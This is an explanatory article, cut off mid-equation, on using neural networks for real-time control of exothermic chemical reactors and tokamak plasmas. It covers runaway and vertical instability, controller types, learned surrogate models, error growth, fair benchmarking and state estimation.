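# Deep learning for real-time control of physical experiments: chemical reactors, fusion plasmas and the safety of learned controllers

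## The control loop and what makes reactors and plasmas hard to control

Real-time control means choosing the inputs to a physical system while it runs, quickly enough for each choice to take effect before conditions change. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is an industrial reactor or a laboratory experiment. In many plants, important quantities, such as the temperature along a reactor tube or the electric current across a fusion plasma, vary over space as well as time. These quantities obey partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the rate of change at each point to how the quantity varies around that point.

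Computers can solve these equations, but often too slowly to control a running plant. The usual method divides the plant into a grid and tracks every grid point as a separate variable. Tao, Zacharopoulos and Theodoropoulos (2024), in *Robust model predictive control for large-scale distributed parameter systems under uncertainty*, note that a controller that has to optimise over so many variables becomes too slow for real-time use. Deep learning can avoid this delay. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Training can take days, but it happens beforehand, and a small trained network needs only tens of microseconds per answer. However, there is weaker assurance that the answer is right, especially outside the range of the training examples. How much that matters depends on the plant, especially on how fast a small error grows.

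### The feedback loop

A feedback controller works in a repeating cycle. Sensors measure the plant, which is the system being controlled. Software uses the measurements to estimate the plant's state, meaning the quantities that determine how it will evolve. The controller compares this estimate with a target and computes a command, which actuators such as valves, heaters or magnetic coils carry out. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because measurements continually determine the next input. The cycle time is the interval between one command and the next.

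Every step in the control loop takes time and adds error. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, cannot measure the height of its plasma directly, so software has to infer it from magnetic sensors around the vessel. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, that used 72 magnetic sensors and the measured coil currents to command 19 coils every 0.1 milliseconds. Signal processing and logging took half of each cycle, leaving 50 microseconds to compute the command. A hazardous plant normally also has interlocks, which are protection systems separate from the controller that force a safe action when the plant crosses a limit.

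### An exothermic reactor

Take a stirred tank through which liquid flows steadily while a reaction inside gives off heat (an exothermic reaction). Heat leaves with the outflowing liquid and through the wall to a coolant. A thermometer supplies the measurement, and a coolant valve is the actuator. The temperature T obeys

V C dT/dt = V (−ΔH) k(T) c − F C (T − Tf) − L (T − Tc)

Here V is the volume, C the heat capacity per unit volume, −ΔH the heat released per mole of reaction, and c the concentration of the reactant. F is the flow rate, Tf the feed temperature, and Tc the coolant temperature, while L measures how easily heat crosses the wall. In *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, Ball and Gray (2012) use balances of this kind to analyse two processes for making explosives.

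The danger comes from k(T), the reaction's rate constant. It follows the Arrhenius law, k = A exp(−E/RT), so it rises almost exponentially with temperature, while the two removal terms rise linearly. With the activation energy E of 122 kJ/mol that Ball and Gray use for nitroglycerine, warming the mixture from 281 to 291 kelvin multiplies the rate constant by about six. If the coolant is at 261 kelvin, the same warming increases the heat flow through the wall by only 50%.

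Suppose that heat release G(T) and heat removal R(T) are equal at the operating temperature, and that the temperature then drifts up by a small amount δ. Treating the concentration as constant for the moment,

V C dδ/dt ≈ (G′ − R′) δ

where G′ and R′ are the increases in release and removal per degree. If R′ is larger, the drift dies away. If G′ is larger, each degree of warming adds more heat than the cooling can take out, δ grows exponentially, and thermal runaway begins. According to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 accidents, the most frequent cause is a failure of the cooling system. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, adds that the temperature itself may not be the main hazard: the pressure that builds up during a runaway can burst the vessel.

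In a flowing reactor, reactant concentration also varies. A rise in temperature uses up reactant, which slows the reaction and lets fresh feed accumulate, so temperature and concentration can drive each other into oscillation. A diagram of steady heat release against steady heat removal cannot show this, and Ball and Gray consider the habit of relying on such diagrams dangerous. In their nitroglycerine model, lowering the coolant temperature below 257 kelvin destabilizes the reactor and sets off oscillations. In their model of the synthesis of RDX, another explosive, the oscillations peak at 317 kelvin, above the roughly 300 kelvin at which exothermic side reactions take over. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) gives a similar example for methyl isocyanate, the chemical involved at Bhopal in 1984, in which the full equations produce a runaway that the heat-balance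 diagram does not show. A controller, learned or not, that cools harder whenever it detects trouble could therefore make matters worse in some reactors.

Stirring keeps the tank at one temperature throughout. In a tubular reactor, conditions change along the tube, and the concentration at position z obeys an advection, diffusion and reaction equation:

∂c/∂t = −v ∂c/∂z + D ∂²c/∂z² − k(T) c

The first term on the right is advection, the flow carrying material along at speed v. The second is diffusion, which smooths out differences at a rate set by D. The last is the reaction consuming the material. A matching equation for temperature has the heat of reaction as a source and the coolant as a sink, and *Spectral, entropy and bifurcation analysis of the dynamics of a reverse-flow system* (2022) pairs the two. Because k depends on T, neither equation can be solved without the other. *Modelling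 Gas-Phase Reaction Kinetics with Guided Particle Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also includes the radial direction, since gas moves faster along the axis of a tube than near its wall.

Actuators can act on different parts of a reactor. *Boundary-controlled irreversible port–Hamiltonian modeling and structure-preserving discretization of tubular reactors* (Zhou, 2026) models a jacket that exchanges heat along the reactor's whole length, in proportion to the temperature difference between jacket and contents. In *Exponential Decay for a Boundary-Controlled Nonlinear Parabolic Reactor Model* (2026), the control input is the concentration at the inlet. Inlet control is harder in one respect, because a correction takes effect downstream only once the flow has carried it there. Meanwhile, a hot spot may form between two thermometers.

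### An elongated plasma

A tokamak plasma is a hot, electrically conducting gas that carries a large current around a ring. Its pressure pushes outwards, and the force between the current and the magnetic field pushes back. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats the plasma as massless on the timescale of control, so that the forces balance at every instant. The Grad–Shafranov equation, a PDE for the magnetic field over the plasma's cross-section, expresses this balance. Solving it with known coil currents and known profiles of pressure and current inside the plasma gives the plasma's shape and position. The controller changes the shape by changing the coil voltages.

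Designers want a plasma cross-section that is taller than it is wide. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, cite a scaling in which the time a plasma holds its heat increases as elongation to the power 0.7. On that scaling, the elongation of about 1.75 planned for Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC would let the plasma hold heat almost 50% longer than a circular one, other things being equal.

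To stretch the plasma, coils above and below it pull on its current. The pulls cancel at the midpoint, but only there. If the plasma slips downwards, the lower coils pull it further down, and *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization* (2014) notes that the pull strengthens with distance from the equilibrium. The metal wall of the vessel slows the motion. A moving plasma induces currents in the wall that oppose the movement, but electrical resistance makes those currents fade, and the plasma creeps on as they do. Physicists call this a resistive-wall mode. A small displacement grows as

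z(t) = z₀ exp(γt)

where γ is the growth rate. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, explain that γ depends on how strongly the plasma couples to the surrounding conductors, and also on elongation, the pressure profile and how the current is distributed inside the plasma. The range is wide. SPARC's thick wall keeps γ to roughly 100 per second or less in the calculations by Nelson and colleagues, whereas the learned controller on TCV held a plasma with an elongation of 1.9 and a growth rate above 1,400 per second. In practice it is the feedback system that limits how far a plasma can be stretched, as Freidberg, Cerfon and Lee (2015), in *Tokamak elongation*, argue.

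When vertical control fails, the plasma drifts into the wall and the shot (one plasma discharge) ends in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement. The plasma first loses nearly all of its heat, a stage called the thermal quench. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) gives about one millisecond for this stage on ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. Then the plasma current collapses. ITER's designers want the collapse to take 50 to 150 milliseconds, to limit the forces on the structure. *Disruption mitigation* (Kruezi, 2024) puts the magnetic energy stored in ITER at up to about a gigajoule, comparable to the energy of a 100-tonne locomotive moving at 500 km/h.

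The collapsing current can also accelerate a beam of electrons to nearly the speed of light. These are called runaway electrons, but they are unrelated to thermal runaway. The beam current has to stay below 150 kiloamperes to protect the wall. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) describes simulations of full-current deuterium–tritium plasmas in which the beam current exceeded 1,000 kiloamperes even with mitigation.

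Disruptions that begin with lost vertical control are probably the worst kind for the wall. Artola, Redl and colleagues explain in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events* (2026) that the energy flows along magnetic field lines into narrow regions, whereas in other disruptions much of it radiates away more evenly. On the JET tokamak in Britain, one such event with 2.2 megajoules of heat in the plasma melted beryllium tiles, while another with 0.21 megajoules did not. Such disruptions can also be common. In a run of 251 shots on EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China, Xing and colleagues counted 95 disruptions and attributed 77 per cent of them to vertical displacement, though they caution that the share depends on the campaign.

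### What a delay costs

Because a displacement grows exponentially, the effect of a delay is easy to calculate. At a growth rate of 1,000 per second, which lies between the figures for SPARC and TCV, a displacement grows by 10.5 per cent during one control cycle of 0.1 milliseconds. If the measurement arrives 1 millisecond late, the displacement grows by a factor of exp(1), about 2.7, before the controller can respond. An error of 5 millimetres would grow to nearly 14 millimetres in that time, and to 37 millimetres with a delay of 2 milliseconds. The 0.1-millisecond cycle and 1-millisecond delay are realistic, since Xing and colleagues use both in their simulation of EXL-50U.

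Power supplies have a maximum voltage, so no command can bring the plasma back once it has moved too far. The plasma moves closer to that limit during any delay. How much further it moves depends on the product of growth rate and delay, which is 1 in the example above. Nelson and colleagues assume a 0.2 millisecond filter on the sensors and another 0.3 milliseconds of lag in the SPARC loop. At a growth rate of 100 per second, the product is 0.05 and the plasma moves only about 5 per cent further before the response arrives, so a faster computer would gain less time than a thick wall does.

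Reactors usually change over seconds to hours. If a temperature error takes ten minutes to grow 2.7-fold, a controller with a one-second cycle lets it grow by less than 0.2 per cent between commands. That leaves time for heavy computation, and often for a human decision, but it does not make the plant safe. In 2012 an employee at a plant in Himeji, Japan, saw white smoke coming from a tank of acrylic acid about an hour before the contents boiled. The tank then exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. In its account, the European Commission partly blames a lack of thermometers, which meant that the reaction was well advanced before anyone could detect it.

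### Four ways to choose the input

The standard industrial method is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It computes the error e between target and measurement and sets the input to

u = Kp e + Ki ∫e dt + Kd de/dt

The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the second to its running sum, which removes lasting offsets, and the third to its rate of change, which damps the motion. The engineer has three numbers to tune and needs no model of the plant. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID controllers dominate the layer that holds temperatures and flows at their set values in process plants. Most tokamaks use some version of PID to control vertical position. But a PID loop acts only on the error it receives. Kumar and colleagues point out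 that a plasma can be exactly at its target height while its growth rate rises to a dangerous level.

A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a model. The engineer approximates the plant near its operating point by linear equations, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the departure of the state from its target, and chooses weights Q and R for the cost

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Q sets the penalty on error and R sets the penalty on effort. For a linear plant, the best controller is u = −Kx, and K can be computed before the plant starts by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. This K is optimal only for the model used to compute it. Xing and colleagues designed an LQR for EXL-50U from one shot and simulated it on another. The controller kept a large offset and never settled within 5 millimetres of the target. With an integral term added, it settled in 79 milliseconds, about as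 quickly as PID.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model during operation as well. In each cycle, it takes new measurements, predicts how the plant would respond to possible input sequences, searches for the sequence that minimizes a cost function, and applies only the first input of that sequence. Its main attraction is that the search directly includes limits on voltages, flows or temperatures, which LQR does not take into account. The search must finish within the cycle time. This is feasible even for some fast magnetic loops when the model is linear and the cost function is quadratic, but generally not when the model is a nonlinear PDE.

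Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error, adjusting it over many attempts to maximise a numerical reward. The policy is usually a neural network that maps measurements to control inputs. On EXL-50U, the policy received the plasma's vertical displacement and returned a coil voltage between −180 and 180 volts. The reward at each step was the reduction in displacement since the previous step, and an attempt ended early if the plasma moved 5 centimetres from the midplane. RL does the computationally demanding search during training, so each control step in operation requires only one pass through the network. Bloor and colleagues warn that standard RL does not by itself guarantee stability or tracking of a target without offset, both of which process engineers expect.

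### Where a neural network enters the loop

Neural networks have other uses in control besides serving as RL policies. A network can be a surrogate model, which is a fast substitute for a slow simulation. Some surrogates are neural operators, which map a whole temperature field to a later one. A network can also estimate the state from sensor readings, supply the forecasts inside MPC, or raise an alarm when an instability is approaching. Another use is retuning a conventional controller. Xing and colleagues report that on the Chinese tokamak EAST, a network identifies the plasma's response during the shot and adjusts the gains of an LQR. On TCV, a single network took over both estimating the plasma's shape and choosing every coil voltage. These uses carry different risks, because a policy's errors go straight to the actuators, whereas a retuning network's errors still have to pass through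 a control law that engineers understand.

It also matters where the training examples came from. Researchers may describe a network as "trained on PDE dynamics" in any of three cases:

- **Training inside a PDE solver.** The controller issues commands to a simulated plant and learns from the response. Degrave and colleagues trained the TCV policy this way, with a solver for the Grad–Shafranov equation and the currents in the coils and vessel.
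- **Training on a solver's output.** The solver runs first and the network learns from the stored results. Kumar and colleagues fitted a surrogate for the growth rate to about 6,000 solutions for ARC, a planned fusion power plant, and Tao and colleagues fitted a recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, to simulations of a tubular reactor.
- **Training on measurements.** The plant obeys a PDE, but nobody solves it. The network learns from records of real operation, such as a tokamak's archive of past shots.

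A network from either of the first two cases lacks any physics that the solver leaves out. The TCV simulator, for example, did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, so the team varied the relevant parameters at random during training to compensate. Measurements reflect the real physics, along with sensor noise, but they cover only the conditions that operators have already tried. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive but doubted that it was varied enough. It held little or no data on the new plasma shapes they wanted to produce.

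## Neural networks that predict how the plant will evolve

A controller that plans ahead needs a forecast of how the plant would respond to each possible input. Surrogate models produce this forecast faster than a physics solver does, and where no good solver exists, they produce it from past measurements alone.

### One step at a time

Engineers start with records of the plant, or of a simulation, and cut them into short steps. Each training example pairs the state x_t and the input u_t with the state one step later, x_{t+1}. Training tunes the adjustable numbers θ of the network f to reduce a loss, typically the mean squared error over N examples:

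L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖x_{t+1} − f_θ(x_t, u_t)‖²

The training program computes how L changes with each number in θ, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

To look further ahead, the software feeds the network its own output:

x̂_{t+1} = f_θ(x_t, u_t), x̂_{t+2} = f_θ(x̂_{t+1}, u_{t+1}), and so on.

In a rollout, the network predicts each state from the one before it and the planned inputs. Only the starting state is measured.

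A plasma changes little in a few milliseconds, so even a network that returned its input unchanged would score well at predicting the next state. In *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks*, Char, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained their network to predict the change in state instead, and scored its forecasts on the change since the start.

### Recurrent probabilistic networks

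A single set of measurements rarely determines what a plasma will do next, because sensors miss some of the conditions that affect it. Two plasmas with the same temperature profile and heating can therefore evolve differently. A recurrent network addresses this by keeping a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the old memory, the new state and the new input. Char and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates set how much of the old memory is kept at each update.

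Their data came from 7,884 shots on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, divided into 25-millisecond steps. The state consisted of 37 numbers. Seventeen were single quantities, such as the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and the other 20 summarized six profiles, which the team had compressed from 33 points each. Another 21 numbers described the actuators.

The network does not output a single value for each quantity. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which define a bell curve, and training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of what actually happened. For one quantity, apart from a constant, this is

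½ [ log σ² + (x − μ)²/σ² ]

A large error adds less to the loss if the network also predicted a large variance, but the logarithm term raises the loss for large variances on every prediction, so the network does not benefit from predicting a large variance every time. The probabilistic loss also improved the predicted means. A version trained to predict single values had about 20 per cent lower squared error on the training shots but 6 per cent higher error on the test shots, which suggests that it overfitted. Removing the memory raised the one-step test error by 20 per cent.

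The test set was the most recent 5 per cent of shots. This is a stricter test than a random sample, because shots from the same day resemble one another and engineers keep modifying the machine. The network's predictions followed the trend of most quantities through a whole test shot, given only the starting state and the actuator settings.

### Neural differential equations

A recurrent network of this kind has to learn everything from data, including facts that physicists could have told it. A neural differential equation leaves room for them. The network supplies the rate of change,

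dx/dt = f_θ(x, u)

and an ordinary numerical solver integrates the equation forward in time. Training compares the resulting trajectory with the measured one and traces the error back through the solver to θ. Since f_θ can be any formula, engineers can write the known physics into it and leave only the doubtful terms to networks.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, did this for the rampdown, the last phase of a shot, in which operators reduce the plasma current. The rampdown often pushes a plasma towards several instabilities, and existing simulators struggle with it. The stored energy W follows a balance of losses and heating:

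dW/dt = −W/τ + I² N₁(x, u) − nV N₂(x, u) + P

Here I is the plasma current, n the density, V the volume and P the power from external heating. N₁ is a network for the heating by the plasma's own current, and N₂ is a network for the energy lost as radiation. The confinement time τ is a conventional power law multiplied by a network correction. The team limited this correction to between 0.75 and 1.25, so even a badly trained network cannot change the power law's result by more than a quarter.

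Building physics into the network reduces the amount of training data it needs. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 311 rampdowns, only five of them from the high-performance plasmas they cared about, whereas earlier networks without built-in physics often needed thousands of shots. On 131 validation rampdowns, most errors were within tens of per cent, but some of the worst 5 per cent were large.

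### Neural operators

Both of these models reduce the plant's state to a few dozen numbers, whereas a neural operator represents the whole field, such as the temperature everywhere along a reactor tube.

The DeepONet design splits the job between two networks. A branch network takes the values of the input field v at fixed points s₁, …, s_m and returns numbers B_i. A trunk network takes a position y and returns numbers T_k. The predicted field at y is a weighted sum of their products:

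G[v](y) ≈ Σ_k Σ_i w_ki B_i(v(s₁), …, v(s_m)) T_k(y)

The trunk accepts any position, so the user can compute the temperature between grid points. Training a large DeepONet is slow, so Fabiani, Siettos and Kevrekidis (2025), in *Equation-Free Coarse Control of Distributed Parameter Systems via Local Neural Operators*, choose the inner weights of both networks at random and fit only the weights w_ki, which turns training into a least-squares problem.

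A Fourier neural operator (FNO) treats the field as a sum of waves. At each layer it takes the Fourier transform F of the field g, multiplies each long-wavelength component by a learned matrix R, discards the short wavelengths, and transforms back. A local term with learned weights W and b runs in parallel. In the version with a shortcut around each layer,

g_new = g + σ( F⁻¹(R · F g) + W g + b )

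where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The Fourier part lets every point influence every other point within a single layer. Its weakness is sharp detail, such as a narrow hot spot, which consists largely of the short wavelengths that the layer throws away. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, add a term based on the local gradient of the field to recover some of it.

### Encoders with linear dynamics

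Control engineers have excellent tools for linear models, including the linear quadratic regulator and fast forms of model predictive control. An encoder tries to make a nonlinear plant fit them. It maps the state x to a new set of numbers z = φ(x), chosen so that

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t

with fixed matrices A and B. A decoder ψ turns z back into physical quantities. The loss penalizes errors in the decoded forecast as well as any failure of ψ to recover x from φ(x), and training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and both matrices together.

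The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman, and a small example shows why it can work. Take the nonlinear system

dx₁/dt = −a x₁, dx₂/dt = −b x₂ + x₁²

and define a third variable, x₃ = x₁². Its rate of change is dx₃/dt = −2a x₃, so the three variables together obey exactly linear equations. Here the right extra variable is easy to find. For a plasma or a reactor nobody knows it, and the encoder has to learn an approximation.

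The example also shows a limitation of the method. If an actuator adds a term u to the first equation, the third becomes dx₃/dt = −2a x₃ + 2x₁u, which is not linear because it contains the product x₁u. Exothermic reactors pose another difficulty because they can have separate cold and hot steady states. A linear model with a fixed input has either one steady state or a continuous family of them, so a single model is unlikely to describe both. Fabiani and colleagues instead find a steady state of a neural operator, perturb the operator around it to get a linear model, and use that model to design a controller for that neighbourhood only.

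### How errors build up

Suppose a model adds an error ε at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor a. Then

e_{n+1} = a e_n + ε, which gives e_n = ε (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

Suppose the network adds an error ε of 0.1 per cent at each step, and existing errors are multiplied by a. If a is 1, the errors add up to 5 per cent after 50 steps. If a is 1.05, they reach 21 per cent after 50 steps and 261 per cent after 100. If a is 0.95, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Whether a network is useful can therefore depend on the plant.

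The factor a depends largely on the plant. For the vertical displacement in the earlier example, a is 1.105 per 0.1-millisecond step, and the error passes 100 per cent within 5 milliseconds. In a stable reactor, the error builds up much less.

In learned models ε is not constant either. As the rollout drifts, the network receives states unlike any in its training data, and its errors per step grow. Csala, De Pascuale and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics*, measured the combined effect. They trained a transformer, a type of network that relates every patch of a field to every other, on simulations of the edge of a plasma in the Korean tokamak KSTAR. The input was the rate at which a valve puffs gas into the vessel, and each step covered 1 millisecond. They trained one version to predict a single step and others on rollouts of up to 10, 50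 or 100 steps. On a gas-puff history that was absent from training, the average errors were:

| Steps ahead | Trained on single steps | Trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| 4,000 | 37.6% | 20.3% |

At 100 steps the two are almost equal, so a short test would not have shown which one to trust. Training on rollouts helps because the network learns to predict from its own imperfect output. But training on rollouts of up to 50 steps took ten times as long per iteration as single-step training, even though the team computed gradients only for the last step of each rollout. Even the best version sometimes predicted negative densities after 1,000 steps.

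Neural operators also accumulate error as they predict further ahead. Huang and Stuart trained a Fourier neural operator (FNO) on a turbulent two-dimensional flow and found that longer training rollouts slowed the growth of error but did not stop it. *Data efficiency and long-term prediction capabilities for neural operator surrogate models* (2025) reports that FNOs trained on single steps of plasma-edge simulations accumulated errors with sudden spikes, which a smooth error formula would miss. The spikes apparently occurred during particular physical events.

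In closed loop, fresh measurements reset the forecast at every cycle, so the forecast needs to be accurate only over the planning horizon, which may be just tens of steps. When a policy trains inside a surrogate, its simulated shots run from start to finish without a measurement, so errors can build up over the whole shot.

### Separating noise from ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the plant is noisy or because the model has too little data. A controller needs a safety margin to handle noise, but where data is scarce, it has reason to avoid those operating conditions or to run an experiment there.

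An ensemble helps to tell them apart. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, sometimes on different resamplings of the data. If M networks predict means μ_i and variances σ_i², the combined variance is

(1/M) Σ σ_i² + (1/M) Σ (μ_i − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first sum estimates noise, including the effect of anything the sensors miss. The second measures disagreement. Suppose four networks all predict an electron temperature of 3.0 kiloelectronvolts, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. They agree, so the uncertainty is noise. If they predict 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, every network is confident but the combined standard deviation is about 0.5. The plasma is probably in a condition that the training data barely cover.

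Char and colleagues checked an ensemble of four networks by counting how often the true value fell inside the predicted 90 per cent interval. When they drew each step at random from the predicted bell curves, the intervals were about right for short forecasts and too wide for long ones. When they used only the means and switched between networks, the intervals were far too narrow. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues scaled the approach up to 25 networks and about 16,000 DIII-D shots.

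Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since networks trained on the same archive can all make the same mistake.

### When a controller changes the inputs

Such a shared mistake can come from the people or controllers who ran the plant while it was generating the data. Consider a reactor whose temperature obeys

T_{t+1} = T_t + d_t − b u_t

where d_t is extra heat from a varying feed and u_t is the coolant flow. Skilled operators watch the feed and set u_t = d_t/b, so the temperature never moves. If the archive holds T and u but not d, a network can fit it perfectly by learning that T_{t+1} = T_t. It will also pass any test on later data from the same operators. But it has learned that coolant does nothing. An optimiser that tries to save coolant will shut the valve, and the reactor will heat up. An ensemble may give no warning, because every member fits the same records and the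 coolant flow stays within its usual range.

Real archives are less extreme than this example, since operators make mistakes and deliberately try things. But replaying past shots still tests a model only on settings that were actually used. When Char and colleagues replayed a shot, they gave the model the operators' actuator settings, so success in this test does not establish that the model would be right about different settings. An optimiser makes this problem worse because it searches many inputs for the best predicted outcome, and some of the inputs that look best will be ones where the model's prediction is too favourable.

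A controller can also push the plant outside the range of the training data. Csala and colleagues extended their test until the gas flow exceeded anything in training. In the physics simulation, the region of strongest radiation settled near the point where the magnetic surfaces cross and then moved into the core, while the surrogate kept predicting that it would oscillate between that point and the wall. An operator relying on that forecast would have missed the contamination risk.

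The measurements used to train a model may also differ from those available during real-time control. Sonker and colleagues trained their models on profiles reconstructed after a shot, which are smoother than the estimates available during one. Their attempt to train directly on the real-time signals failed because of the noise.

Publishing a forecast before running the experiment is a more convincing test. Wang and colleagues used their model to plan rampdowns from a plasma current of 170 kiloamperes, 20 per cent above the previous high-performance shots, where they had no rampdown data. Both attempts ended successfully. In one, the measurements mostly fell within the predicted range. In the other, a heating beam failed and an unexpected magnetic instability appeared, and the plasma strayed further from the forecast. In an earlier shot, a small error in the gap between plasma and wall had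 raised the vertical growth rate tenfold, and the plasma was lost. The plan had assumed perfect control of the gap, so the team added gap errors to the simulations, and a later shot with similar errors remained stable. Two successful shots are limited evidence, but they test the response to inputs that nobody had tried, which is what matters for control.

### Accuracy and speed

Recent plasma surrogates vary widely in speed. At the fast end, *Neural network predictions of plasma confinement loss in Wendelstein 7-X pellet-fueled discharges* (2026) describes a small network for a German stellarator, a machine that confines plasma with twisted external coils. The network predicts only the time left before the plasma drops out of a state of improved confinement, and it does so in under 5 microseconds on an ordinary processor. That would fit within the 50 microseconds available to the magnetic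 controller on TCV.

Networks take longer to predict whole fields. *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (2026) reports a network that turns five control parameters into two-dimensional maps of the plasma edge within milliseconds, with errors below 2.6 per cent. It is five to six orders of magnitude faster than SOLPS-ITER, the standard physics code for this region. *Machine learning prediction of plasma behavior from discharge configurations on WEST* (2026) describes a transformer trained on 550 shots from WEST, a French tokamak. The model explains on average 94 per cent of the variation in quantities such as stored energy. It takes about 0.1 seconds to run, which is fast enough for planning a shot but far too slow for magnetic control.

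A large speed-up over a solver does not guarantee real-time operation. The surrogate by Csala and colleagues takes 9 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor to predict 1 millisecond of plasma. The solver SOLPS-ITER needs about 300 seconds on 16 processor cores for the same millisecond, so the surrogate is more than 30,000 times faster but still nine times slower than real time. The model by Wang and colleagues tracks only a few global quantities and simulates about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor. It runs many at once, which suits a search over possible plans.

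For reactors, Fabiani and colleagues tested their neural operator on the Liouville–Bratu equation, in which heat diffuses while a heat source grows exponentially with temperature, much like the runaway reaction described earlier. The stabilizing controllers designed with the learned operator were consistent with those designed with a conventional solver. However, the equation is simpler than a real reactor, which also has flow, several reacting substances and imperfect sensors.

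### Are learned solvers really faster?

Many of these speed-ups are measured against the slow, accurate solver that produced the network's training data. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) argue that this is unfair because a conventional solver also runs faster if the user accepts a coarser answer. They ask that any comparison hold accuracy or running time equal and use an efficient conventional method for the equation being solved.

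McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluids. Sixty of them, or 79 per cent, broke at least one of these rules. One claimed a million-fold speed-up for a surrogate model of magnetohydrodynamics, the fluid description of plasma. When they reran ten of the comparisons against stronger solvers, the conventional method did better in seven. The speed-up in the best-known FNO result fell from 1,000 times to 7 times when the comparison used a high-order method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A DeepONet that was 24 times faster than the original solver was 10 times slower than the stronger one. They also suspect that failures go unpublished, because none of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results reported only negative ones.

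Brandstetter's reply, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), still calls the approach promising but accepts that fair comparison has been difficult and argues for harder benchmark problems. Later work has mostly produced smaller speed-ups. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsened the conventional solver until its accuracy matched the network's, and found that the network was twice as fast for the heat equation and four times as fast for advection.

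Huang and Stuart give the most favourable recent result. Leaving out the computation used for training, they compared an FNO with well-chosen solvers at equal accuracy. For moderate accuracy the network was about ten times faster on the turbulent flow, on both ordinary and graphics processors. It was faster because it replaced many small time steps, which have to run one after another, with a single large one, not because it did less arithmetic. For high accuracy the conventional solvers did better. On flow through porous rock, the network's error levelled off near 0.5 per cent. The error fell roughly as the number of training examples to the power −0.3, so halving it would take about ten times the data.

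Training also takes computing time. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that, for a similar porous-rock problem, an FNO with an error below 1 per cent saves time overall only after more than 30,000 uses. They also find that the 440-fold speed-up per use in the original FNO paper's showcase application falls to about 1.5-fold when all the computing time is included.

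Some of these objections matter less in control. A controller that calls its model once per millisecond makes 30,000 calls in half a minute, so the computation used for training soon stops mattering. Moderate accuracy may also be enough, because feedback corrects small errors. The objection about coarse solvers still applies in full, so before adopting a surrogate, an engineer should check whether a conventional solver on a coarse grid would meet the same deadline. The solver's errors are better understood and shrink predictably as the grid gets finer.

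McGreivy and Hakim excluded control problems from their review, and their argument does not directly apply to networks trained on measurements. Char and colleagues point out that plasma simulators need extra information, such as the density at the edge, and are often inaccurate even with it. There may therefore be no good solver to compare a network with. The fair comparison is then with a simpler model fitted to the same shots, such as a linear one, but Char and colleagues compared their network only with other neural networks.

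## Working out the plant's state from its sensors

A forecast has to start from the plant's present state, and sensors rarely measure all of it. A tokamak's magnetic sensors sit outside the plasma. A chemical reactor's thermometers respond within seconds, but measuring the composition of its contents can require a laboratory test, and the contents will have changed by the time the result comes back. Software therefore infers the missing quantities from the available measurements. The controller acts on this estimate, so any error in it affects the next command.

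### Inferring a reactor's composition

In the stirred tank described earlier, the temperature carries information about the composition because the reaction gives off heat. Rearranging the heat balance for the concentration c gives

c = [V C dT/dt + F C (T − Tf) + L (T − Tc)] / [V (−ΔH) k(T)]

Thermometers and a flow meter supply everything on the right-hand side of the equation that is not a known constant. Engineers call this kind of calculation a soft sensor.

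Its weak point is the term dT/dt. Suppose each temperature reading has a random error of about 0.1 kelvin and readings arrive once a second. The difference between two successive readings is then typically off by 0.14 kelvin, about eight times the real change in a tank warming by 1 kelvin per minute. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the estimate.

An observer avoids this differentiation. It runs a model f alongside the plant and corrects the model in every cycle:

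x̂_{t+1} = f(x̂_t, u_t) + K (y_t − h(x̂_t))

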